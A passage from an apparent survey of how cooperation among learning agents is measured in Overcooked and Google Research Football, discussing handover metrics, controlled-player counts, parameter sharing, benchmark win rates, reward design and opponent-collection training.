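- **Non-looping:** the giver never gets the object back in the same state, and the receiver has not held it in that state before.

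For example, suppose Ann puts an onion on the central counter at step 40, which makes "onion on counter" true. At step 46 Ben picks it up, which he can do only if that condition is true. He drops it in the pot and later serves the soup. Ann is the giver and Ben is the receiver. The onion reached the goal and never went back to Ann, so this counts as one constructive interdependence.

Now suppose Ben puts the onion back on the counter, and Ann picks it up and carries it to the pot herself. The first of the two handovers doesn't count because Ann got the onion back unchanged, and the second doesn't count because she had already held it. The onion ended up in a soup, but passing it back and forth achieved nothing. Without the non-looping condition, a pair could raise its count by repeating such exchanges.

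The condition can also exclude real help. Biswas and colleagues describe a nurse in a rescue game who hands over a medical kit to free her hands, then takes it back and treats a victim. The handover counts as useful only if the researcher records it as a change in the kit's state.

A more serious limitation in Overcooked is that much of the teamwork involves no object. Two cooks in Coordination Ring may have learned to circle in the same direction and never collide, yet have a count of zero. A low count therefore means that the cooks seldom used each other's work, but they may still have coordinated their movements well.

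Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, use a measure that can detect coordinated movement. They divide the mutual information between the two cooks' actions, A₁ and A₂, by √(H(A₁)H(A₂)), which gives a number from 0 to 1. But two cooks may act together because both are reacting to the same finished soup, so a high value does not show that either helped the other.

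### How often teams passed things on

Biswas and colleagues used Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination to test agents trained by four methods. Each method first creates a varied group of partners and then trains an agent to cook with them. Fictitious co-play (FCP) uses saved self-play agents as partners. MEP adds a reward for variety among the partners. HSP gives partners different preferences about events in the kitchen, to imitate people's habits. COLE, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, concentrates on the partners that are hardest for the agent to work with.

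The agents played with human proxies and with people. The researchers recruited 36 people from their university, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. After a practice round, each person played 16 rounds with different agents. Each cell below gives the average score, followed by the average number of constructive interdependencies.

| Agent | Counter Circuit, proxy | Counter Circuit, people | Forced Coordination, proxy | Forced Coordination, people |
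|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 / 7.5 | 76 / 1.9 | 200 / 35.0 | 57 / 11.4 |
| MEP | 140 / 1.1 | 50 / 0.9 | 180 / 29.5 | 44 / 8.7 |
| HSP | 160 / 4.5 | 41 / 1.4 | 180 / 30.0 | 61 / 12.1 |
| FCP | 100 / 6.0 | 23 / 1.0 | 120 / 24.0 | 35 / 7.1 |

In Counter Circuit, people and agents made fewer than two useful handovers per round on average, whichever agent was playing. The score was also a poor measure of how much the partners used each other's work. With the human proxy, MEP scored 40 points more than COLE with about a seventh as many useful handovers. In self-play, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE had 10.2 constructive interdependencies to HSP's 1.8.

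For the teams with human players, the correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reasonable guide to cooperation when cooperation is required, but not when it is optional.

The first half of this conclusion is true almost by arithmetic. In Forced Coordination, three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup, so a team should make about four useful handovers for every 20 points. COLE averaged 57 points with people, or 2.84 soups, which should take 11.4 handovers, the number in the table. For the other three agents, the same calculation comes within 2% of the measured average. Useful handovers and score measure nearly the same thing in this kitchen, so their agreement is little evidence of how well the partners worked together.

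The study also measured how often the agents acted on offers of help, meaning actions that a partner could build on, such as putting an onion on the counter. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the agents ignored between 70% (COLE) and 98% (FCP) of the offers people made. Participants still rated the agents' responsiveness there slightly above neutral, at 3.3 out of 5.

Some of these offers were probably unintentional. A person may put an onion down to free a hand for a dish, or supply more onions than the partner needs. Even in Forced Coordination, where players can score only by passing things, the agents left 37% to 41% of offers unused. But if surplus onions were about as common in Counter Circuit, unintentional offers can't explain most of the ignored offers there.

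A test with a scripted partner gives clearer evidence of whether agents rely on their teammates. In the Counter Circuit layout, the partner kept putting onions on the central counter, and the agent only had to collect them, cook and serve. MEP ignored 76% of these offers, COLE ignored 89%, and HSP and FCP ignored all of them. Teams with MEP scored 43 points, teams with COLE scored 36, and teams with HSP or FCP scored nothing.

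A preference for working alone probably does not fully explain the zeros, because an agent that ignored the onions could have made soup by itself. Perhaps the partner was in the way, or the agents had never seen so many onions on the counter. Gessler and colleagues found that plates left on counters could paralyse agents in a similar way.

### Rewarding agents for relying on each other

Biswas and colleagues then trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents with an additional reward:

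r = r_task + 0.3 × r_teaming

Here r_task is the usual reward for soup and r_teaming is the reward for constructive interdependence. Over 5 million training steps, the agents with the extra reward learned to make more useful handovers, while those with only the usual reward hardly improved at this. The two groups earned similar rewards for soup.

A small incentive was enough to bring out joint strategies, which supports the idea that ordinary training leaves them undiscovered. It is less clear that the agents became better teammates. If passing onions is faster, agents that learned to do it well should have served more soup, but these agents did not. They may have passed onions inefficiently, or passing may help less than researchers assume. Biswas and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and report training curves but no games between the new agents and people.

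### When working apart is the better plan

Low interdependence is a sign of poor cooperation only if the partners would have done better by relying on each other more. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate this from the kitchen. It compares specialists, who each do part of the job, with generalists, who each make whole soups in parallel.

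Their formula adapts Amdahl's law, which predicts how much faster a computer program will run on several processors. For two cooks, the expected speed-up from working in parallel is

S = 1 / Σᵢ (fᵢ / sᵢ)

where fᵢ is the share of the work that goes into subtask *i*, and sᵢ is 2 if both cooks can do that subtask at once and 1 if only one can. Suppose 80% of the work is of the first kind and 20% involves a pot that only one cook can use at a time. Then S = 1 / (0.8/2 + 0.2/1), or about 1.67. With plenty of pots and space, S is 2. Two cooks working independently are then twice as fast as one, and handovers may only add waiting time. If S is close to 1, a second generalist adds almost nothing and the cooks should divide the work.

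When Mieczkowski and colleagues trained agents in a range of kitchens, the agents tended to specialise more where the formula predicted less benefit from parallel work. But as the number of possible situations grew, agents often specialised even where working in parallel would have been more efficient. This is the opposite of the error that worries Biswas and colleagues.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since cooks can specialise without handing anything over the counter, as when one fills the pot and the other serves the soup. It is debatable whether the handover measure should count this, because the soup becomes ready through cooking, not as the immediate effect of either player's action. The answer depends on which facts the researcher lists as effects.

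Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, show how much the best division of work depends on the room. They generated new kitchens in three stages:

1. A neural network trained on kitchens designed by people proposed new ones in a similar style.
2. A second program made the fewest changes needed for both players to be able to reach the important objects.
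3. A search program simulated play in the repaired kitchens and looked for ones that led to different ways of working.

In some of these kitchens, the dispensers, pot and serving counter lined a narrow corridor, and the best joint plan was for the cook in the corridor to do everything. In others, each cook had a pot nearby and worked independently. These teams did very well because nobody had to wait. A count of their handovers would have been low, but passing more onions would probably have slowed them down.

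Fontaine and colleagues then had 27 people play in 12 of the generated kitchens with a robot that ran the same program throughout. In kitchens chosen for uneven work, the person and the robot differed significantly more in how many ingredients they handled (p < .001) and how many deliveries they made (p = .01). In kitchens chosen for smooth teamwork, the two moved at the same time more often (p < .001). The time they spent stuck did not differ significantly, because people quickly gave way. A researcher who tested the robot in only one of these kitchens could easily mistake an effect of the layout for a trait of the robot.

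### Comparing a team with one cook

A fair test of reliance needs two reference scores for each kitchen, the best a pair can achieve and the best one cook can achieve alone (J₁). If a pair scores no more than J₁, the second cook has added nothing. Two equally placed cooks who work independently can score at most 2J₁, so a pair that scores higher must be helping each other. A score between J₁ and 2J₁ could come from independent work or from cooperation, so a count of handovers is useful there. A low count is not a fault if the pair is already close to the best joint score. The same comparison could reveal a football team that depends mainly on one attacker.

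Biswas and colleagues don't report either reference score for Counter Circuit. In the test with the scripted partner, they compare each team's handovers with the number expected if both players had followed the passing plan. The expected number is 4.4 for COLE, 6.6 for MEP and 0 for the two agents that served nothing. It evidently depends on how the tested team performed, so it cannot represent the best joint plan.

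To discard poor human games, Carroll and colleagues estimated what one person would score alone. These estimates are a rough substitute for J₁. Over 400 steps, they are about 73 points in Cramped Room, 93 in Asymmetric Advantages, 50 in Coordination Ring and 60 in Counter Circuit. The trained pairs that Gessler and colleagues tested score 2.7 to 4.3 times as much. This doesn't prove that those agents help each other, because people are slower than the agents. A fair comparison would need an equally well-trained agent cooking alone.

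For teams that include a person, the score a person can reach alone is the more relevant comparison. In Counter Circuit, people averaged 76 points with COLE, 50 with MEP, 41 with HSP and 23 with FCP. If the rounds were about as long as a standard episode, three of the four kinds of team did worse than one competent person would have done alone. That would be stronger evidence of poor cooperation than the low handover counts.

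*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent tests, includes something close to a solo test. In one scenario of its version of Counter Circuit, the partner never moves, and the agent has to realise this and do everything itself.

When an agent is skilled, a good team score is likely to hide how little its partner contributed. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes a study in which the agent could do most of the cooking by itself. People probably kept improving over the episodes, but the team's score hardly reflected it. They tended to deliver soups and leave the onions to the agent, and this division of work made no visible difference to the score.

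Researchers can also make cooperation necessary without changing the kitchen, by using a partner that does only half the job. *PopGen* used partners that only prepared soup or only served it. When the partner filled and started the pots, the study's own agent served 8.1 soups per episode, compared with 5.6 for a self-play agent and 3.0 for FCP. This test shows directly whether an agent does the work its partner leaves undone, without requiring them to pass onions over a counter.

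### How little a cook may need to know

An agent that relies on its partner may not need to know much about that partner in advance. In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked how little an agent can know about its partner and still play optimally. A driver, for instance, has to know which side of the road others use, but not where they are going.

They treat two partner policies as equivalent if they have the same set of best responses:

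π ~ π′ if and only if BR(π) = BR(π′)

This sorts all possible partners into classes. An agent has to know which class its partner belongs to, but nothing else about it. If there is only one class, the agent can choose an optimal policy without knowing anything about its partner beforehand.

Lauffer and colleagues calculated these classes for some very small Overcooked tasks. In one, called Locked-in, two cooks have seven steps to put a tomato in a pot and add an onion exactly one step later. There are two classes, which differ in who fetches which vegetable. When the pot blocks the cooks' view of each other, there are six classes, because the cooks also need to agree whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6.

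In a small version of Coordination Ring, the cooks have 11 steps to get an onion and a tomato into the same pot. Lauffer and colleagues found only one class, even though the cooks can choose different vegetables, pots and routes. Each cook can see what the other is doing and adjust, so they need no prior agreement. The researchers conclude that advance knowledge matters in Overcooked only when both cooks must choose at the same moment between incompatible plans. They think such moments are rare, and suggest that this is why agents trained without human data can work fairly well with people.

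The calculation for Coordination Ring covers only partners who play optimally, even after a slip, so it may not apply to a clumsy human. It also describes what an ideal agent could do by watching its partner and adjusting. Ordinary self-play agents often fail with unfamiliar partners in the full-sized Coordination Ring, presumably because they never learned to do this.

An agent can also depend heavily on a partner it needs to know little about. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination layout, for example, the cooks rely on each other completely but need hardly any prior agreement.

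## How many football players the learning agents control

In Overcooked, learning agents usually control at least one of the two cooks, and often both. A football team has eleven players, and learning agents may control ten of them or only one at a time. A score from an "11 against 11" match may therefore come from ten agents working together or from one agent playing alongside a hand-written program.

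### One player at a time

By default, one policy controls only the active player and takes over the receiver after each pass, so it never has to predict what a teammate will do with the ball. In Dec-POMDP notation, *n* is 1. The learner still has to fit in with ten teammates, but the built-in AI controls them with fixed rules.

Kurach and colleagues used this setting for their main benchmark scores. A 2020 competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, also used it and attracted more than 1,000 teams. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that entrants controlled one designated player at each step. The winner, WeKick, had learned by self-play. The first similar contest to ask entrants to control several players at once was held in 2022, at the IEEE Conference on Games.

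Readers cannot tell from a scenario's name how many players are learning. Song and colleagues list "3 versus 1 with keeper" as a game of four against two, because each side also has a goalkeeper. The number of opponents can also vary under the same name. In the harder counter-attack drill, agents trained with a method called CDS faced three opponents, while those in a later system, TiKick, faced eleven.

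Researchers using two or three learners may not be able to choose which players the learners control. Kim (2020) noted in a question to the simulator's developers, *Is there a way to control which player we control?*, that users could set only the number of controlled players. The simulator seemed to give learners control of whichever players were closest to the ball. If so, a learner may control a winger at one moment and a defender at the next.

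### One, two or three attackers

Kurach and colleagues ran one small experiment with more than one controlled player. In the drill with three attackers, they trained a single policy to control one, two or all three attackers, and left any others to the script. After 50 million steps, the average scores were 0.68, 0.81 and 0.86, which roughly equal goals per attempt.

Controlling more players made learning slower at first. One likely reason is that the number of possible action combinations grows quickly. One player has 19 possible actions, two players have 361 combinations, and three have 6,859.

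The learner already controlled the ball carrier in the one-player version, so controlling more players mostly let it decide what the other attackers did without the ball. Controlling a second player added 13 goals per 100 attempts, and controlling a third added 5. Two learner-controlled attackers and a scripted third may already be enough to beat a lone defender most of the time.

But one policy made all the decisions, so the experiment does not show that three agents learned to cooperate. Adding a controlled player also removed a scripted one, so the score could have risen because the script positions attackers badly. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare one policy that controls all three attackers with three policies that each control one, and with a learner whose two teammates follow a better script.

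Song and colleagues found that separate agents did about as well as a single network in the same drill. This makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, so joint control may matter little with so few players. However, the two studies used different training methods.

### Handing control back to the script

Scripted teammates affect a team's score even when the learner does nothing to help them, because they run into space, mark opponents and win the ball back. It is therefore useful to compare the score with that of a team controlled entirely by the built-in AI, since the difference is what learning added.

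This is harder to judge if the policy can choose when to use the script. Policies used the player-switching action this way until Kurach and colleagues removed it. A later official set of 20 actions brought back a similar option by adding a "built-in" action to the usual 19, which lets the script choose that player's move.

In *TiKick*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used this action to turn recordings of WeKick, a one-player agent, into a team of ten. They recorded what WeKick did with its active player over 21,947 matches against itself. When a model trained on these recordings controlled all ten outfield players, the players huddled around the ball. The active player is usually the one nearest the ball, so the model had learned to go for the ball and had no examples of how to play away from it.

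Huang and colleagues filled this gap with the built-in action. At each step of the recordings, they labelled the active player with the action WeKick had chosen and every other player with "built-in". About nine in ten labels were then "built-in", so a network could imitate the recordings well by choosing little else, and the first version tended to do so. To correct this, they gave the other actions more weight in training and then penalised the network for choosing the built-in action for the active player.

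Each version played 500 full matches against the built-in AI. The first version won 83% of them, the version with new weights won 89%, and the version with both the new weights and the penalty won 93%. The final system, which also learned more from the most successful matches and moves, won 94%.

The script alone cannot explain these wins, because a team that always chose the built-in action would be the built-in AI playing itself, and would presumably lose about as often as it won. The results also improved when the researchers discouraged the network from using the script for the active player. But in the recordings, the other nine players always handed control to the script. TiKick's win rate is therefore good evidence that it learned to play the ball well, but much weaker evidence that ten players learned to work together.

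Song and colleagues raise this objection to the claim by Huang and colleagues that TiKick is the first learned system to play full matches with many controlled players. It does not apply to their results in the short drills, where Huang and colleagues left out the built-in action. For these drills, they removed the last layer of the trained TiKick network and continued training with ordinary reinforcement learning. In four of the five drills, the players reached their best scores within a million steps.

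Song and colleagues advise against the built-in action because the goal is for agents to learn complex control themselves, although it greatly sped up early training in their study of full matches. The script often makes a sensible move, so an untrained agent that uses it encounters good play much sooner than one that acts at random.

The action can still be useful in experiments. One of the simulator's developers suggested it to Kim as a way to choose which players to control. The researcher takes control of the whole team, then always selects the built-in action for the players the script should move. The researcher decides in advance where the script helps, so a reader can allow for it.

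Song and colleagues let a script control the goalkeeper, so their "11 against 11" has ten learners and their "5 against 5" has four. The scripted goalkeeper can make saves, so a clean sheet is partly due to the script. A learner in goal cannot make saves because it has the same 19 actions as an outfield player.

Song and colleagues also write rules by hand that block actions unlikely to be useful. For example, a player cannot shoot when the ball is far from the opponent's penalty area. These rules speed up training against the built-in AI, but the researchers remove them when training against stronger opponents, because players are more likely to learn finer control without them.

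### Players who affect the result

Even a team with ten learners may depend on only a few of them. In the two counter-attack drills, Song and colleagues have learning agents control every player except the goalkeeper, but only the four attackers start near the opponent's goal. The other six start in their own half and have little chance to affect the result before the attempt ends. In the corner drill, nearly everyone is close together and the policy has to coordinate the whole group.

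Trained teams generally do worse in the corner drill than in the counter-attack drill, and Song and colleagues suggest that this is because more players matter in a corner. But the drills differ in other ways too. A corner starts with a fixed kick into a crowded area, while a counter-attack starts with open space ahead.

The distant players also make it harder to interpret what the team has learned. All ten players receive the same reward when an attacker scores, including a defender who stood still in the other half. The shared reward does not show which players earned it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. A policy may therefore learn to win counter-attacks without learning anything useful about how the six distant players should behave.

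A simple test would be to replace some of the players with the script, or make them stand still, and see how far the score falls. Counting passes or shots is less reliable because a player who distracts defenders may make a goal possible without ever touching the ball. Song and colleagues found that in full matches, one key player usually took the shot while the teammates distracted the defenders.

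### Shared weights and joint decisions

The number of controlled players can also differ from the number of policies. Researchers often train a single network and give every player a copy, which is called parameter sharing. Each player still acts on its own observations, so ten players with one policy make ten separate decisions at each step.

Sharing weights makes training more efficient, because every player's experience improves the same network. It also means that no player has a teammate that learned to play differently. A good result shows that copies of one policy can play together, much as a good self-play result does in Overcooked.

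Sharing a network can make it harder for players to take different roles. Suppose two midfielders are equally close to a loose ball, and the team gains 4 points if exactly one of them chases it and nothing otherwise. If the players share a network and cannot tell themselves apart, they must follow the same rule. The best they can do is chase with a probability of one half, which earns 2 points on average. With different policies, one player could always chase and the other never, which would earn 4 points every time.

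The loss can grow quickly with the size of the team. Suppose *n* players have to split into two fixed halves, one going left and the other right. Two of the 2ⁿ possible combinations are correct, so identical players choosing at random succeed half the time when *n* is 2, but only once in 512 attempts when *n* is 10. Wen, Kuba and colleagues cite this kind of exponential loss in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) as a reason not to force players to share weights.

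This problem is rarely as severe in football, because players stand in different places and so observe different things. Song and colleagues also include the observing player's identity in the richer of their two sets of observations. In their tests, separate networks for each player did slightly better than a shared one in some of the drills but worse in the counter-attacks, and took considerably longer to train.

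Wen and colleagues' Multi-Agent Transformer goes further and lets the players decide jointly during the match. One network chooses the players' actions one at a time, taking into account the actions it has already chosen, and all the players then act in the same step of the game. In the example with the loose ball, the first midfielder might chase it, and the second would then stay back.

The method relies on a result about the advantage of an action, which is how much better the team can expect to do with that action than it does on average. Let *o* be everyone's observations and aₘ the action of player *m*. The advantage of the whole team's choice is then

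A(o, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(o, a₁) + A₂(o, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(o, a₁, …, aₙ)

Each term on the right is the gain from one more player's action, given the choices already made. Suppose each midfielder chases half the time, so the team's average score is 2. If the first one chases, the expected score is still 2, so that player's advantage is 0. If the second then stays back, the score rises to 4, an advantage of 2. The two advantages add up to 2, the team's improvement over its average.

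The players can therefore improve the team's choice one at a time. Ten players then consider 10 × 19 = 190 actions instead of 19¹⁰ (about 6 trillion) combinations. The equation holds for any order of players, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier players influence later ones, and that researchers are still studying how the order affects performance.

This arrangement makes the team problem much less decentralised. The network has all the information available to any player, and no player has to predict a teammate's next action. The network still has to find a good plan and work out which actions led to a goal, but it is closer to a single controller than to a team of separate agents. The same is true in Overcooked when one language model chooses the moves of both cooks. The network also could not coordinate this way with an unfamiliar teammate, because it would not have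 that player's choice in advance.

Players that are trained together may still make decisions separately. *TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trained a successor to TiKick without recorded matches, using an objective that improves several players' policies together. A reader still has to check what each player knows during a match, because the training objective does not specify it.

### A checklist for football results

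Before treating a football score as evidence of cooperation, a reader should check three things:

- Which players do the learners control, and can those players affect the result?
- How many policies are there, and does each player decide separately?
- Which actions can the players choose, and can any of them hand control to the script?

The answers differ widely among the experiments described here.

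| Experiment | Players controlled | Who decides | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle competition, 2020 | One at a time | One policy | The usual 19 |
| Three-attacker drill, Kurach and colleagues | One, two or three | One policy for all of them | The usual 19 |
| Full matches, Huang and colleagues | Ten | Each player, with a copy of one network | The usual 19 and "built-in" |
| Full matches with shared weights, Song and colleagues | Ten | Each player, with a copy of one network | The usual 19, some blocked at times |
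| Full matches with the Multi-Agent Transformer, Song and colleagues | Ten | One network for the whole team | The usual 19, some blocked at times |

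## What a win against the built-in football opponent shows

Most published football scores come from matches against one opponent, the scripted built-in AI. A high win rate shows that a team has found a way to beat that script. How much it shows about teamwork depends on what the training rewarded, when the episodes ended and how the script defends.

### Seven methods on the same tasks

In 2023, Song and colleagues tested seven training methods on six drills and two full matches, using the same rules throughout. They measured the percentage of episodes that each team won. A team wins a drill by scoring before it ends, and a match by finishing with more goals than the built-in AI.

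Five of the methods are policy-based, meaning they directly adjust how likely each action is, as PPO does. IPPO trains each player on its own information, and MAPPO adds a critic that uses information about the whole game. HAPPO and A2PO update the players one after another. MAT, the Multi-Agent Transformer, uses a single network to choose the whole team's actions. QMIX and QPLEX are value-based. They estimate how much reward each action will lead to, and each player takes the action with the highest estimate.

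| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | HAPPO | A2PO | MAT | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and shoot | 93.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 73.7 | 66.0 | 70.4 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 58.1 | 68.8 |
| 3 versus 1 | 91.7 | 90.0 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| Corner | 50.4 | 50.5 | 47.9 | 59.7 | 71.0 | 20.0 | 28.8 |
| Easy counter-attack | 85.7 | 88.9 | 78.0 | 80.9 | 89.3 | 57.5 | 43.3 |
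| Hard counter-attack | 71.6 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 56.3 | 33.8 |
| 5 against 5 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 95.0 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 11 against 11 | 52.7 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 59.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the highest average win rate that the method reached during training, which flatters all of them a little.

In 3 versus 1, only four points separate the best and worst policy-based methods, and these methods also nearly solve five-a-side. Their scores differ most in the corner drill (23 points), followed by the hard counter-attack, "run, pass and shoot" and the 11-a-side match (14 to 15 points each). MAT came first in seven of the eight tasks, but it is the only one of the seven methods in which the players don't decide separately, so its lead is weak evidence of how well separate agents can cooperate.

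The team won 59.7% of its 11-a-side matches, and some of the rest were probably draws rather than losses.

### Why the value-based methods won no matches

Song and colleagues suggest that QMIX and QPLEX did badly because the number of possible situations and joint actions grows quickly with the number of players. The difficulty of assigning credit probably made their results worse. Li and colleagues point out that when a plan takes hundreds of steps, it is hard to tell which agents and which steps mattered.

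QMIX also restricts how it combines the players' estimates, but this is unlikely to be the main reason it won nothing, because QPLEX combines them more flexibly and also won nothing. Under QMIX's restriction, raising one player's estimate can never lower the team's. QMIX therefore cannot represent the values in the earlier example of two midfielders and a loose ball, where chasing is the better choice for one midfielder if the other stays back, and the worse choice if the other chases too.

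Exploration is another likely cause. Value-based methods usually explore by making each player act at random some of the time. In *Mingling Foresight with Imagination*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) reduced the share of random actions from 100% at the start of training to 5%. If a new move requires three players each to pick one particular action out of 19 in the same step, and none of them would normally pick theirs, random choice at the 5% rate would produce the move about once in 55 million steps. Song and colleagues trained their teams for 100 million steps in the full matches.

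A lack of variety among the players is a less convincing explanation. The 2021 paper *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced CDS, a method meant to stop players that share a network from all behaving alike. It adds a term from information theory to the training objective to encourage the players to explore different behaviour. Song and colleagues used the CDS versions of QMIX and QPLEX, so the zeros in the table come from methods that already include this remedy.

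The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers carefully tuned the policy-based methods for their benchmark but took the code and settings for the value-based ones from the CDS paper. Kurach and colleagues had a value-based agent, Ape-X DQN, that beat the hard built-in AI by an average of 1.20 goals in full matches. It controlled one player at a time and trained for 500 million steps. The zeros are therefore evidence about controlling many players with limited training, and don't show that value-based methods cannot learn football.

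### What the reward pays for

Kurach and colleagues also measured how much the checkpoint reward affects results in full matches. A team receives this reward for moving the ball towards the opponent's goal. They trained Ape-X DQN and IMPALA, a policy-based method that collects experience from hundreds of simulated games at once. Each table cell gives the average goal difference after 500 million steps.

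| Built-in AI | IMPALA, goals only | IMPALA, with checkpoints | DQN, goals only | DQN, with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.14 | 12.83 | 8.16 | 7.06 |
| Medium | −0.36 | 5.54 | 2.01 | 2.18 |
| Hard | −0.47 | 3.15 | 0.27 | 1.20 |

With the checkpoint reward, IMPALA went from losing to the hard built-in AI by an average of half a goal to beating it by an average of three. DQN improved much less against the hard AI and did slightly worse against the easy one. The choice of reward can therefore change the result of a comparison between two training methods.

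The checkpoint reward adds at most 1 per episode, as much as a single goal. In a full match that a team wins by several goals, most of the reward comes from scoring. In a drill that ends with the first goal, the checkpoints can supply half of the maximum. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both the scoring and checkpoint rewards in a drill with one attacker, who can earn up to 2. An average of 1 could mean either that the attacker always carries the ball through every zone but never scores, or that it scores half the time and otherwise loses the ball at once.

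Rewarding only goals can produce a different problem. When Song and colleagues trained five-a-side teams this way, the teams kept the ball and hardly ever attacked. The researchers think the teams conceded goals early in training, before they had learned to score. Keeping the ball then looks like the best option, because a goalless draw earns 0 and a defeat earns less. Such a team would have good possession statistics without having learned to create a chance. The problem was milder in 11-a-side, perhaps because a larger team is more likely to score by accident.

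A reward can also determine a team's style. Song and colleagues trained some teams with an extra penalty for being far from the ball, and the players learned to chase it in a group. Huang and colleagues had treated similar crowding as a fault in TiKick, but here the penalty encouraged it.

### What the end of a drill leaves out

In most of the original drills, and in all six that Song and colleagues used, the episode ends when the attackers lose the ball. They chose this rule so that the teams would not have to learn to defend. It also means that a risky move does the team much less harm if it fails.

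Suppose that a hurried pass through the defence leads to a goal 30% of the time, and patient play 25% of the time. In the drill, the hurried pass is better. In a match, the opponents may counter-attack after winning the ball. If they score from 15% of the failed passes, the hurried pass is worth a net 0.30 − 0.70 × 0.15, or about 0.20 goals. Patient play is then better if its failures rarely lead to a goal for the opponents. Training only on the drill gives a team no incentive to learn this.

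Two versions of the corner drill share the same name. In the original, Kurach and colleagues let play continue after the attackers lost the ball, so the opponents could score and a team's average could be negative. Song and colleagues ended the episode when the attackers lost the ball, so their best result of 71.0% is not comparable with results on the original drill.

Xu, Li and colleagues used another rule in three small drills: the episode ended when the ball returned to the attackers' own half. The attackers could lose the ball near the opponents' goal and still try to win it back, but they could not take it back past the halfway line to restart the attack.

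### How the winning teams play

Teams trained with different methods learned to pass to one another, at least in drills that last only a few seconds, and their moves were much the same. With three attackers against one defender, the central player passes to a teammate on either side, who attacks from there. In the counter-attacks, the players make several passes until the ball reaches a winger, who shoots. In the corner drill, a player in the penalty area moves into space, receives a high pass and shoots.

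The full-match teams that Song and colleagues trained rely more on one attacker, with the others acting as decoys. Their defenders often move forward together to catch opponents offside. Roughly, an attacker is offside if they are closer to the goal than the last outfield defender when a teammate passes the ball forward. The researchers describe the teams as exploiting weaknesses in the built-in AI, and would like to see more passing.

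The offside trap is teamwork in the sense that every defender has to move up, since one who stays behind keeps the attackers onside. But the built-in AI doesn't learn from its mistakes, so it can fall into the same trap all match, whereas human forwards would start timing their runs more carefully after a few offside decisions. The defenders may therefore need only a fixed routine, without any ability to judge what their opponents will do next.

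It is harder to tell whether the decoys have learned to draw defenders away, since a player who happens to stand in a useful place may also attract a scripted defender. The 71% success rate in the corner drill also suggests that the script defends poorly in some situations, since professional teams score from a far smaller share of their corners.

A tactic can be both good teamwork and an exploit. One of the five-a-side teams trained by Song and colleagues learned to send a player forward to distract the goalkeeper while a teammate at the back shot from a distance. The two players had to work together, but the researchers named this team "GKBug" because the tactic relies on a flaw in the scripted goalkeeper. Every team in their setup has the same kind of goalkeeper, so testing against other opponents would not reveal that the tactic depends on this flaw.

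Playing a different opponent is a useful test of most other tactics. Changing the difficulty setting is a weaker test because it mainly affects how quickly the built-in AI reacts and leaves its strategy much the same.

### Beating the team that beats the script

Kurach and colleagues showed how misleading a single opponent can be. They trained agent A against the medium built-in AI in full matches. Then they froze A and trained agent B only against A. They repeated the experiment five times and averaged the goal differences:

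- A beat the built-in AI by 4.25 goals.
- B beat A by 11.93 goals.
- B against the built-in AI averaged −0.27, which is roughly level.

B had learned to exploit A's particular weaknesses, which was of little use against the built-in AI because it didn't share them. If strength were a single quantity that added up from match to match, B would have beaten the built-in AI by about 16 goals. A's own win over the built-in AI may have depended just as much on that opponent's particular weaknesses.

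The learning agent controlled only one player at a time, so the experiment tested adaptation to an opponent, not cooperation among learners. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in five-a-side games with several learners. Their first team beat the built-in AI, and their second team beat the first but lost to the built-in AI.

### Training against a growing collection of opponents

The two five-a-side teams came from a procedure called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which is meant to overcome this problem. It starts with a small collection of teams, in this case only the built-in AI, and repeats four steps:

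1. Every team in the collection plays every other team, and the results go into a table.
2. A program uses the table to calculate a Nash equilibrium, which gives the probability of facing each team.
3. A new team trains against opponents drawn with these probabilities.
4. The new team joins the collection.

By the eleventh generation, the newest team could beat every other team in the collection, including the built-in AI. This is better evidence of general skill than beating the built-in AI alone, though the new team had trained against those same opponents.

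The researchers also trained teams with different rewards to get opponents with different styles. They sometimes adjusted a team by hand or picked the most promising one to continue with. They accept that others may be unable to reproduce the full process, and have released the trained teams for use as opponents.

#### Fictitious Cross-Play

A team can also get stuck because improving would require several players to change their policies together. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a local equilibrium, in which no player can improve the result by changing its policy alone, from a global equilibrium, in which no team can improve its result even if all its members change together.

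They illustrate the difference with a game between two teams of, say, ten players, who each choose 0 or 1. If each team has at least one player who chooses 1, a team's payoff is its own number of 1s minus the other team's. But a team of all 0s beats a team of all 1s by a small amount, say 1 point.

If both teams choose all 1s, the payoff is 0. A player who switches to 0 alone lowers the team's payoff to −1, but if all ten switch, it rises to +1. A team that improves one player at a time will therefore stay at all 1s. The researchers prove that a broad class of self-play methods, starting from random policies, will almost certainly miss the global equilibrium when the teams are large. Overcooked agents that never learn to pass onions may face the same kind of obstacle.

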